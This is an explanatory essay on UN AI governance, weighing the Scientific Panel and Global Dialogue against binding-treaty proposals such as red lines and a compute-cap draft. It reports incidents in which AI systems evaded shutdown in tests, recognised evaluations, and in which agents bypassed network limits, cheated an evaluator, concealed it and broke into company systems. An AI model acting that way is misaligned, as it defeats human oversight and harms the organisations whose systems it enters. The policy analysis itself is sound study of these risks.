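# Should UN governance of AI start with soft institutions or a binding treaty?

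## Why the UN chose soft institutions

The UN has two main bodies for governing AI, and neither can tell a government what to do. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who assess evidence about AI. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups. Member states agreed to create both in September 2024 and settled their mandates in August 2025.

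Diplomats, researchers and campaigners disagree about whether the UN was right to start with soft institutions. Supporters say governments need a shared understanding of the risks, and some practice in discussing them, before they can write good rules. Others want governments to negotiate a binding treaty now. Some favour a general treaty with details to be added later, and some, including the signatories of the 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines, want a short list of bans.

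### The legal terms

*Soft law* means international commitments that create no legal obligation. Declarations and most UN General Assembly resolutions are soft law. One example is the Pact for the Future, which world leaders adopted in September 2024 and which Just Security, a law and policy journal, described as non-binding. A *soft institution*, such as the Scientific Panel, is a body that studies, discusses or advises but cannot make binding rules, inspect or punish.

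A *binding treaty* is a written agreement that creates legal duties for the states that ratify it. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, for instance, requires member states to destroy their chemical weapons and admit inspectors. A *framework convention* is a treaty that sets general duties and a decision-making process and leaves detailed limits for later, as the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change did in 1992. These limits usually come in a *protocol*, a further treaty attached to the first; the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 added emission targets for industrialised countries. A *red line* is a use or behaviour of AI that states would agree to prohibit outright, such as a weapon that picks and kills people without human control.

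A binding treaty can be ineffective if it requires very little of its members, while a body without legal powers can sometimes create serious consequences for those that disobey it.

### The advice of 2024

The plan for the two bodies comes from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. Secretary-General António Guterres convened the Advisory Body in October 2023. Its 39 members came from 33 countries and served in a personal capacity, and it consulted more than 2,000 people, according to the press release *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (United Nations, 2024).

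The experts found gaps in representation, coordination and implementation. To measure representation, they checked which countries had joined seven AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the 2019 principles of the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies), a 2023 statement by G7 ministers and the declaration from the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven, while 118 countries had joined none. Those 118 included 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African group and 44 of the 54 in its Asia-Pacific group, but none of the 29 in its group of Western European and other states.

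The count leaves out the UN's own texts, such as UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI and two General Assembly resolutions of 2024. Several of the seven initiatives also came from groups with closed membership. The figure of 118 therefore counts governments excluded from richer countries' discussions of AI, though they may still have taken positions on it elsewhere.

The Advisory Body warned that without coordination, separate initiatives could become incompatible regimes. It noted that many UN agencies deal with aspects of AI but none covers it as a whole. It was blunter about implementation, saying that compliance often depended on goodwill and that practice did not match the rhetoric.

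It made seven recommendations:

1. an international scientific panel on AI;
2. a policy dialogue on AI governance, twice a year;
3. an exchange where standards bodies would compare definitions and measures for AI systems;
4. a network of training centres to build up skills and access to computing power;
5. a global fund for countries that cannot afford data, computing power or training;
6. a framework of common principles for the data used to train AI;
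7. a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to support the rest.

None of these would oblige a government to limit anything. A forum open to every country directly addresses the complaint about exclusion, and it may reduce confusion between initiatives. It is much less clear how a panel and a dialogue would make anyone keep existing promises.

### Why the Advisory Body did not propose an agency

The Advisory Body's terms of reference invited detailed recommendations on the functions, form and timeline of a new international agency for AI. The Body's members declined to recommend one, for several reasons.

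One reason was political. They wrote that the case for an agency that could monitor, verify and enforce "has not been made thus far", and member states had shown little interest in an expensive new organisation. They also judged options by what the UN could realistically achieve within a year. Another reason was uncertainty. They had consulted people who expected boundless benefits and people who feared extinction, and did not know who was right.

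The Advisory Body also doubted that the obvious model, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would suit AI. Under the IAEA, states get help with peaceful nuclear technology and in return accept safeguards against its use in weapons. The Advisory Body argued that this works because nuclear energy involves well-defined processes and specific materials, much of them under state control, and because nuclear weapons are costly to build and hard to hide. AI, by contrast, is a loose term for many things, private companies hold much of the capability, and AI weapons may be neither costly nor hard to hide. The agencies for civil aviation and shipping seemed no better as models, since they deal with settled technologies whose civilian uses are easy to tell apart from military ones.

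These reasons do not all have the same weight. Governments' lack of interest in a binding treaty can change in a year, but the technical difficulty of knowing what an inspector would inspect would remain even if it did.

The Advisory Body wrote that states might later need an institution with powers to monitor, report, verify and enforce, if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. Its possible thresholds were the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain, the deployment of systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence", which it did not see in the systems of 2024. An agency could then set safety standards, monitor systems that might threaten international peace, investigate incidents, check compliance and coordinate emergency responses. A global mechanism might also become essential to formalise red lines.

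This position carries a risk that its authors recognized. AI systems are fast and opaque, so a government that waits for a threat to appear may respond too late. The authors proposed a "watching brief", with scientists looking for emerging threats and a regular dialogue to discuss the findings. But they did not say how to measure any of the thresholds or who would declare that one had been crossed. They suggested only that the panel might commission research on the matter, and left member states to decide whether to open formal talks.

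### The case for starting soft, and the objection to it

Political scientists have a general explanation for why governments so often choose soft institutions. In "Hard and Soft Law in International Governance" (2000), Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal described an international agreement as softer when it binds governments less strongly, states less precisely what they must do, or gives less authority to a third party such as a court or an inspectorate.

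Precise, binding agreements are harder to reach than soft ones. A government that accepts a binding rule on a technology it does not understand risks being constrained later in ways it could not foresee, so it will bargain harder over the wording or stay out. Abbott and Snidal call a state's loss of control over its own decisions a "sovereignty cost", and they expect it to be greatest where an outside body gains authority and where national security is at stake. Soft commitments are easier to negotiate and leave states with more control. States can learn how a rule works before it binds them, and states with very different interests can sign the same text. By this reasoning, soft law is attractive for AI because the technology changes rapidly and has military value, and because there is a wide gap between the countries that build it and the rest.

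The theory does not settle the argument in the UN's favour, because it explains what governments will find easy to accept rather than what would reduce a danger. Abbott and Snidal also argue that hard law makes promises credible, which matters most when each party would gain a lot by cheating and fears that the others will. Anyone who sees frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, as a race between rivals can find a reason to want a treaty in the same article. The article also makes the gap between the two camps look smaller, because a framework convention with vague duties and no inspectorate would be legally binding but still fairly soft by Abbott and Snidal's measure.

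The main objection to soft commitments is that they change little and let governments appear to act while putting off hard decisions. Laura Caroli and Matt Mande came close to this view in *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* (2025), an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. They called the outcome a "minimum common denominator" and thought the Dialogue mattered more as a signal of political will than for any immediate effect on regulation. They saw little near-term relevance in it because the United States rejected global governance of AI outright, but they considered the broad participation an achievement in itself.

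The best evidence for starting with soft institutions comes from the Advisory Body's study of past institutions. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to combat money laundering, is not based on a treaty. It issues recommendations, and member countries review one another's compliance. Countries and companies that fall short suffer reputational damage, and much of the enforcement comes from financial markets. The task force also responded quickly when terrorist financing became a concern, which might have been harder for a treaty body.

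That example is a better argument for soft law than for the institutions the UN created. The task force reviews individual countries, and those that fail can suffer financially. Neither the Scientific Panel nor the Global Dialogue reviews any government's conduct, and markets don't react to their conclusions. The Advisory Body's other favoured precedent, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), is closer in form because it also assesses science and has no power over states. But its reports go to a treaty conference where governments can make decisions based on the findings, and AI has no such conference yet.

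In 2024, the realistic alternative to soft institutions was probably no agreement at all. This is plausible given what the Advisory Body heard from member states. The talks that followed partly support it, since governments took eight months to agree on the mandates of two bodies that have no power to bind them.

### From the report to resolution 79/325

The Advisory Body published its final report on 19 September 2024. Three days later, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a digital technology annex to the Pact for the Future. Diplomats had been negotiating the Compact for months, so the Advisory Body influenced it more through its interim report of December 2023 and its briefings than through its final report.

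The Compact is soft law. In paragraph 56, states committed themselves to a scientific panel and a dialogue. According to slides that the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence prepared afterwards, states did not create a global fund but asked the Secretary-General for ideas on voluntary financing. They also asked him to propose an office to coordinate digital work across the UN system, building on the existing office of his technology envoy. The proposed standards exchange was reduced to an appeal to standards organisations to cooperate, and the data framework to scattered references.

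The Compact left the design of the two bodies to further talks, which Costa Rica and Spain led from January 2025. The first full draft, of 19 March, provided for a committee of 20 experts appointed by the Secretary-General and an advisory committee of 40 elected by the General Assembly, according to *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) by CADE, a civil society project that followed the negotiation. By 15 May the plan was for a single panel of 40, whose members an independent committee would choose. A new "Plenary on AI" would elect half of that committee and the Secretary-General would appoint the other half, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025).

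The draft of 4 June dropped both the appointment committee and the Plenary. It also required the panel's report to be "non-prescriptive" and removed the names of the UN agencies that were to provide staff, according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) called this version "a clear regression". The group, which works on human rights and digital policy, objected to a process that states would dominate and to the cut in civil society's role. It also wanted the Dialogue to avoid outcomes negotiated by states alone, so it was not advocating treaty-making there.

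The eighth paragraph of the drafts, on what would follow from the Dialogue's first meetings, shows how far states were willing to go towards agreeing on substance.

- On 4 June 2025 the United Nations draft foresaw a substantive chapter on AI governance in the review of the Global Digital Compact.
- On 24 June 2025 the next United Nations draft went further, with a separate General Assembly resolution on AI governance, for adoption before that review.
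- On 17 July 2025 the planned resolution became a declaration in the United Nations draft. Governments would still negotiate it, and companies and other groups could endorse it.
- The final text of 26 August provides for consultations, in which states are to agree on "common understandings on priority areas".

Even the strongest of these versions would have produced only soft law. The requirement that governments negotiate a formal document by a set date disappeared. Later treaty talks can build on that kind of document.

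Negotiators strengthened or expanded other provisions. The early June draft only encouraged candidates for the Scientific Panel to disclose conflicts of interest, but the final text required it. The Panel's updates to the General Assembly went from one a year to up to two. The passages on help for developing countries grew longer with each round.

Much of that last change reflects pressure from the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries that spoke alongside China in these talks. On 19 February 2025, the group asked for a panel modelled on the IPCC, with governments in its plenary and the ability to commission new studies. It set out its demands more fully on 14 March. The table compares the main ones with the result.

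| G77 demand | Final resolution |
|---|---|
| Governments form the Panel's plenary and elect its bureau | 40 experts in a personal capacity, who elect their own co-chairs |
| No selection committee | None; the Secretary-General proposes members and the General Assembly appoints them |
| Ability to commission studies | Synthesis of existing research |
| Fellowships or training through the Panel | No such programme, but a promise to inform the UN's wider capacity-building |
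| A Dialogue separate from existing meetings | Up to two days a year, on the margins of other UN meetings |
| A government track leading to policy recommendations or similar outcomes | One meeting with a segment for governments, and a summary by its co-chairs |
| No high-level review of either body | The General Assembly may decide on their continuation in 2027 |

The G77 wanted stronger institutions than it got, with governments in charge of them, which is not the same as wanting a treaty. Some of its demands would have put the Panel's independence at risk by placing governments above the scientists. Caroli and Mande report that many Western states preferred an expert-driven body for that reason. When the text came to the General Assembly, the Group of 77 (2025) joined the consensus but warned others not to mistake its flexibility for a retreat from its priorities, which still included "a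 clear outcome for the dialogue".

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote on 26 August 2025. Members of the Scientific Panel serve for three years, and no more than two may share a nationality or affiliation. They produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, along with thematic briefs when they see fit. The Dialogue alternates between Geneva and New York, and its agenda includes safe and trustworthy systems, human rights, open-source models and the compatibility of national rules. Both bodies must keep to the non-military domain, and the Secretariat supports them from existing resources.

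The resolution leaves out two of the Advisory Body's ideas that bear on the Body's plan for deciding when to go further. The Body wanted states to use the dialogue to voluntarily share reports of serious AI incidents that had overwhelmed a national agency, but the resolution does not include this. States also did not ask the Panel, or anyone else, to judge whether AI had reached one of the thresholds for considering a stronger institution, although the Panel can describe evidence relevant to those thresholds.

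### Guterres and the Bridgetown summit

Guterres's position has changed more than once. In June 2023 he told reporters that he would favour an AI agency modelled on the IAEA, but that only member states could create one. By September 2024 he supported the incremental plan, although he told the General Assembly that month that AI was one of two existential threats, along with the climate crisis. A year later, he called the two new bodies a "significant step forward" at their launch, according to UN DESA's *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance* (2025).

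Guterres asked for more at the Special Summit on AI Safety, which the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026, weeks before the end of his term. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at that year's General Assembly, up from three in 2017. Guterres called on states to develop, within a year, a "principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" with independent and credible oversight, according to an AFP report in The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Speaking to reporters at the close, he more cautiously asked states to "begin discussions" on such a framework, according to a UN News report in allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

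The framework Guterres proposed included shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. This would restore something states had left out of the 2025 resolution. The summit's own document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, dealt largely with investment in AI capacity in poorer countries.

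He did not call for a treaty, although the word "framework" may suggest a framework convention. He spoke of principles and oversight, and the reports of his remarks mention neither ratification nor legal duties. He has been far more explicit about autonomous weapons. In 2023 he asked for a legally binding ban by 2026, and in Bridgetown he repeated his support for prohibiting them. He has changed his view of what an international institution should do about AI in general, since independent oversight of frontier models goes well beyond a panel that summarises research. He has left the legal form of that oversight open, and states could set it up by treaty or through a voluntary system of peer review.

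His successor will inherit the request, which has a deadline of November 2027. That falls during the General Assembly session in which states are due to review the Global Digital Compact and may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. The consultations on "common understandings" are meant to inform that review, and they are the only part of resolution 79/325 in which governments have committed to agree on anything about how to govern AI.

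## What the UN bodies have done and how governments have responded

The General Assembly appointed the Scientific Panel in February 2026. The Panel published a preliminary report on 1 July, five days before the Global Dialogue opened in Geneva, and has since added two shorter briefs, each on a single topic. Most governments that took a position supported this work. The United States, which has most of the world's computing power for AI, opposed it.

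### Choosing the Panel

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the Panel in an open call in autumn 2025, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel. Guterres then proposed 40 members, taking account of expertise, region, gender and governments' nominations. The 21 men and 19 women come from 37 countries, and only China, Germany and the United States have two members each. Eight members are from Africa, where few governments had joined any of the initiatives that the Advisory Body counted, so the Panel clearly improves representation.

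The Assembly had created the Panel by consensus, but the United States insisted on a vote over its members. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 117 states voted in favour and two, the United States and Paraguay, voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine's delegate supported the Panel but suspected that Russia's nominee had a conflict of interest. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote, so the result is better evidence that few governments wanted to block the Panel than that most were keen on it.

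China's representative asked the new members to treat capacity-building, meaning help for poorer countries with skills, data and computing power, as a "core issue". Britain's representative asked them to agree on rules for using evidence and handling disagreements, and to publish those rules.

The members first met on 3 March and elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. UN staff support the members but do not direct their scientific work, and no UN body reviews or approves their findings.

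### The preliminary report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had less than four months to write its first report, the *Preliminary Report* (2026), and plans a fuller one for 2027. The report gives considerable space to the benefits of AI. For example, more than three million researchers use protein structures predicted by the AI system AlphaFold. The report also lists harms that are already happening, including AI-generated child sexual abuse material and several deaths linked to chatbots that reinforced users' beliefs.

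They found that a few countries and companies dominate AI. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, but adoption in the global South lags far behind. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, while most other countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise even to assess them.

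The most worrying findings concern control. AI agents are systems that can plan and act towards a goal with little supervision. One study the Panel cited found that the length of certain software tasks they can complete was doubling every four to seven months. Nobody has a reliable way to keep highly autonomous systems under control. In laboratory tests, some systems violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading systems are also getting better at recognising when someone is testing them, which makes the tests less informative.

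On governance, the Panel found dozens of instruments meant to build ethics and human rights into AI, but they are fragmented and their effectiveness is rarely measured. It also described an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence to make good decisions but may get it too late to act. This is a good reason to have a panel that gathers evidence quickly. It also supports the case for starting treaty talks now, because waiting for the Panel to reach firm conclusions carries its own risk. At the launch, Guterres urged governments, "Do not wait," according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026).

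The Panel came close to advocating a policy when it discussed testing. It warned that without independent checks like those for medicines and aircraft, "assurance of safety largely depends on developer goodwill", as The Stack, a technology publication, reported. But it made no recommendations, because Resolution 79/325 requires its reports to be non-prescriptive and, according to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, the co-chairs also wanted to keep the work from becoming politicised. The report leaves out military AI, as the resolution requires, and the members judged the evidence on the wider economy and the environment too uneven for firm conclusions.

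In its report, the Panel defined AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argued that this wording leaves out the people who design and train the systems, more so than the OECD and EU definitions on which the Panel drew. Salvaggio pointed out that the Panel later traced harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment. This would matter in treaty talks because negotiators have to decide whether a duty falls on developers, on the companies that deploy a system or on states.

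### The briefs on loss of control and capacity

The first brief, dated 21 September 2026, dealt with an incident between May and July involving AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks. The agents got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*.

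The Panel defines loss of control as people having no dependable way to steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. Bengio named three conditions for it: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the capability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. He said in the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that all three had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The Panel warned that stopping these agents does not prove that people will be able to stop more capable ones, but it did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen.

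The Panel concluded that a failure at one company can affect others, including companies abroad, and that each company or government knows of too few incidents to spot all the patterns alone. This supports sharing incident reports internationally, which the Advisory Body proposed in 2024 but states left out of resolution 79/325. The Panel also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. It described practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options, without recommending any.

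One of the Advisory Body's thresholds for a stronger institution is the prospect of AI that nobody can control. The brief provides evidence on this threshold, but the Panel did not try to judge whether AI had reached it.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, thought the Panel had misread the incident. Virginia Dignum had been a member of the Advisory Body. In their view, the agents predictably took a harmful shortcut because OpenAI had given them a fixed goal, closed off the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced few rules. The three wanted governments to hold companies liable, which requires no agreement about catastrophic risks. The Panel had discussed liability, but saw difficulties in proving causation, defining reasonable care and covering losses too large for one firm.

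If careless companies are the main problem, a few national governments could do much to address it without a treaty, because most of the leading companies are in two countries. If current training methods tend to give capable agents goals of their own, as the Panel fears, better security at one company will not be enough, and other countries have more reason to want a say. The incident fits both explanations, though the Panel wrote that the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity.

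The second brief, in November, addressed the capacity-building that China and the Group of 77 had asked for. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports the Panel's advice that a country can benefit from AI without building frontier models, by using existing systems, adapting openly available ones or building narrower systems for particular tasks. Good local data has the most uses but attracts the least investment. In some languages with little digital text, users can also get around a model's safety protections more easily, according to *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary by the UN Innovation Network (UNIN).

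### Which report is AI's IPCC?

Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second full edition of a study that governments commissioned at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The two projects overlap in their findings on advanced AI but differ in most other ways.

| | Scientific Panel | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | General Assembly resolution | Agreement among governments at the Bletchley summit |
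| Authors | 40 members whom the Assembly appointed | More than 100 experts, with advisers whom governments and international bodies nominated |
| Secretariat | UN digital office, with ITU and UNESCO staff | UK AI Security Institute |
| Scope | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Capabilities, risks and safeguards of general-purpose AI |
| Main audience | All UN member states, through the Global Dialogue | Governments at the AI summits |

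The Safety Report has more specialists and a narrower subject, so it can go further into technical questions such as how to test a model. Its weakness is political, because one government's institute houses its secretariat and countries that took no part in the summits have little reason to regard its conclusions as their own.

The Panel is the closer match for the IPCC, because it has a standing mandate from the UN and reports to a meeting open to every state. But governments don't approve its report, whereas they approve the summary of each major IPCC report line by line, alongside the scientists. That process is slow and can blunt the language, but a government that has approved the text finds it hard to dispute the science later in negotiations. Any government can ignore the Panel's report without contradicting itself. Approval doesn't guarantee continued support, however, and the United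 States announced in January 2026 that it would leave the IPCC.

Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, called this balance between scientific freedom and political legitimacy a "fragile equilibrium" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The Group of 77's proposal for a government plenary would have shifted the balance towards legitimacy. States instead chose an arrangement that favours speed and independence, which probably explains how the Panel could publish a brief on the OpenAI incident within about two months of the incident's end.

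### Geneva and the AI summits

El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The Panel expected more than 30 of its 40 members to attend, according to a United Nations (2026) press release. Delegations had received the report less than a week before the meeting. At the Dialogue, Guterres repeated that humans must stay in control of AI. The Stack reported that the conference's leaders had little or no faith in AI companies and their customers to regulate themselves.

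The Dialogue could not turn that view into a commitment, because it ends in a summary by its co-chairs rather than a text that governments agree on. The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, under new co-chairs. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) advised them to let the Panel's work guide the consultations beforehand and the structure of the meeting.

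The summits that began at Bletchley have moved faster than the UN. In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there recognising that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. Six months later, Bengio's team presented an interim version of the Safety Report at a summit in Seoul. At the same summit, 16 AI companies promised to define the risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. The UN took almost 22 months from the Global Digital Compact to the Panel's first report, and it has asked no company for a comparable promise.

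All of these commitments were voluntary, however, and agreement among the governments soon weakened. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration. New Delhi hosted the next summit in February 2026. Small meetings can act quickly when the main powers want the same thing, but a change of government in one of those countries can undo much of the progress. The UN process is slower and its texts are vaguer, but it includes countries that the earlier initiatives left out, and it continued after its most powerful member objected.

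### The United States and China

The American objection is fairly new. In March 2024 the United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which called for safe, secure and trustworthy systems, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote. Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025. That September, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected efforts by international bodies to establish "global governance of AI" at a Security Council debate on the subject. In the February 2026 vote on the Panel, the American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to regulate technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

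Neither body can regulate anything, so her objection applied to the UN's involvement itself. This weakens one of the main arguments for soft institutions, that they can attract states that would refuse a treaty. The UN made these two bodies about as undemanding as it could, and the United States still voted against the Panel. But the objection did the Panel little harm, because a panel of scientists can work without American approval, and two Americans sit on it. A treaty limiting frontier AI would be far less useful without the United States, given its share of the computing power.

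The reversal took 18 months, from the March 2024 resolution to Kratsios's speech. A later US administration could change the policy again, but treaty designers cannot count on that.

China has moved the other way, towards more international bodies. In July 2024 the Assembly adopted, again without a vote, a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. A year later Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. China has stressed sharing the benefits of AI and giving developing countries an equal say, which wins it support in the Group of 77. Help with skills and computing power would not limit China's own companies, so China's enthusiasm for these institutions is weak evidence that it would accept binding restrictions on frontier models.

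### The Security Council and the Manchester Compact

The Panel and the Dialogue are both limited to non-military matters, so military uses of AI have come up in the Security Council. At the Council's September 2025 debate, Guterres and Bengio briefed the members, and Guterres asked for legal reviews, human accountability and safeguards against misuse in military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The Council met again on AI and international security on 23 September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into outside systems. Bengio attended the meeting, which took place two days after the Panel published its brief on loss of control. iTnews' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks* (2026) reported that AI leaders warned the UN of growing security risks the same week.

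The Security Council is the only UN organ that can impose binding duties on every member state without ratification. In principle, it could require states to report serious AI incidents or restrict certain systems. But the United States and China can each veto a resolution, so turning to the Council would not avoid the disagreement between governments.

Britain, which declined to sign in Paris, now wants a political agreement among the largest economies. In a Downing Street statement on 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The proposal overlaps closely with what Guterres asked for in Bridgetown a week earlier. The G20 includes the United States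 and China, but most of the countries that gained a voice through the UN process are not members.

### Participation and changed conduct

The best-documented achievement so far is participation. More countries have joined the UN discussions on AI than joined the earlier initiatives, they share a scientific text, and their votes and speeches have put their positions on record. It is much harder to tell whether anyone now acts differently. No published evidence yet shows that the Panel's findings have led a government to change a law or a company to delay a model.

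It is too early to call that a failure, because the preliminary report is only five months old and governments rarely legislate so quickly. A treaty signed in 2025 would probably still be awaiting ratification. A fairer test will come in 2027, when regulators and companies will have had time to adopt independent testing or start sharing incident reports. Even then, it will be hard to separate the Panel's influence from that of the incidents, since a government that tightens its rules after agents break into a company's systems might have done so without the UN's advice.

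## What a binding treaty would contain and whether it could be verified

The best-known demand for a treaty is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. Its signatories urge governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award, several leading Chinese scientists and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, who now chair the Scientific Panel, also signed. This gives opponents a reason to question the Panel's neutrality, even though the Panel cannot recommend a treaty.

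The campaign gives examples of red lines but does not endorse a particular list. Some would ban uses of AI, such as letting an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons, scoring citizens on their behaviour, or deceiving people into thinking a chatbot is human. Others would ban systems with dangerous abilities or behaviour, such as those that copy themselves without permission or that people could not shut down after losing control of them. Governments have already accepted a few of these ideas in soft law. UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance in 2021, and the American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons.

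The campaign's plan for 2026 was more modest than its headline demand. By the end of the year, the campaign wanted either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a statement by willing governments launching them. It also suggested that the Scientific Panel publish a brief on red lines and that the Geneva Dialogue define some in an outcome document, but neither happened.

The idea of international red lines for AI has gained support within the UN. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for them in September 2026 (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). He also wanted independent verification (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'*, 2026). But on 24 November, Secretary-General Guterres was still asking the Security Council for common baselines for frontier AI and common methods of verifying risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls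 for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). An enforceable agreement can no longer be reached by 31 December.

### Two fuller designs

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Its Framework Convention requires governments to keep their own use of AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but lets each government decide how to deal with private companies. It exempts national defence, activities that protect national security, and most research on systems that are not yet in use. It would therefore do very little to limit how a company trains a frontier model.

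The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction, wants a treaty that goes much further. Its draft treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 operations (individual calculations), fewer than many 2025 models needed. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, developers would have to submit their code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve in writing.

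| | Red Lines campaign | Council of Europe convention | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must join | All states eventually, though willing ones could start | Five states to bring it into force, at least three of them Council members | The United States and China first, then nearly everyone |
| What it bans or caps | A short list of uses and behaviours, still to be negotiated | Nothing outright, but members must consider banning uses that violate its principles | Superintelligence, large training runs and research that leads towards it |
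| Who inspects | National regulators and an independent body like the IAEA | National oversight bodies; governments report to a conference of members | A technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors |
| What follows a breach | Penalties for companies under national law; none specified for states | Negotiation between the governments | More monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes |

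The MIRI draft allows strikes even against countries that never joined. Inspectors could demand access to a suspicious site within 24 hours, but only if the United States and China both agreed. This is a weakness, because either could block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to rely on their own intelligence agencies as well.

Other proposals fall between these. According to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Haydn Belfield would combine an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA with a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A 2023 draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Advocates of a cap disagree about where to set it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals.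 Four would prohibit training above a fixed size, with limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold difference.

### The case for negotiating now

Treaties are slow to negotiate. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the START nuclear treaty on and off for nine years, while the length of some software tasks that AI can complete doubles within months. This makes the Scientific Panel's "evidence dilemma" especially awkward for treaty negotiators.

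Waiting also makes a treaty harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think large secret state-run AI facilities probably don't exist yet, but governments may build them once they see AI's strategic value. They also point out that nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous system. Once such a system exists, governments have to control how people run it as well as how companies train new ones, which requires much more intrusive checks.

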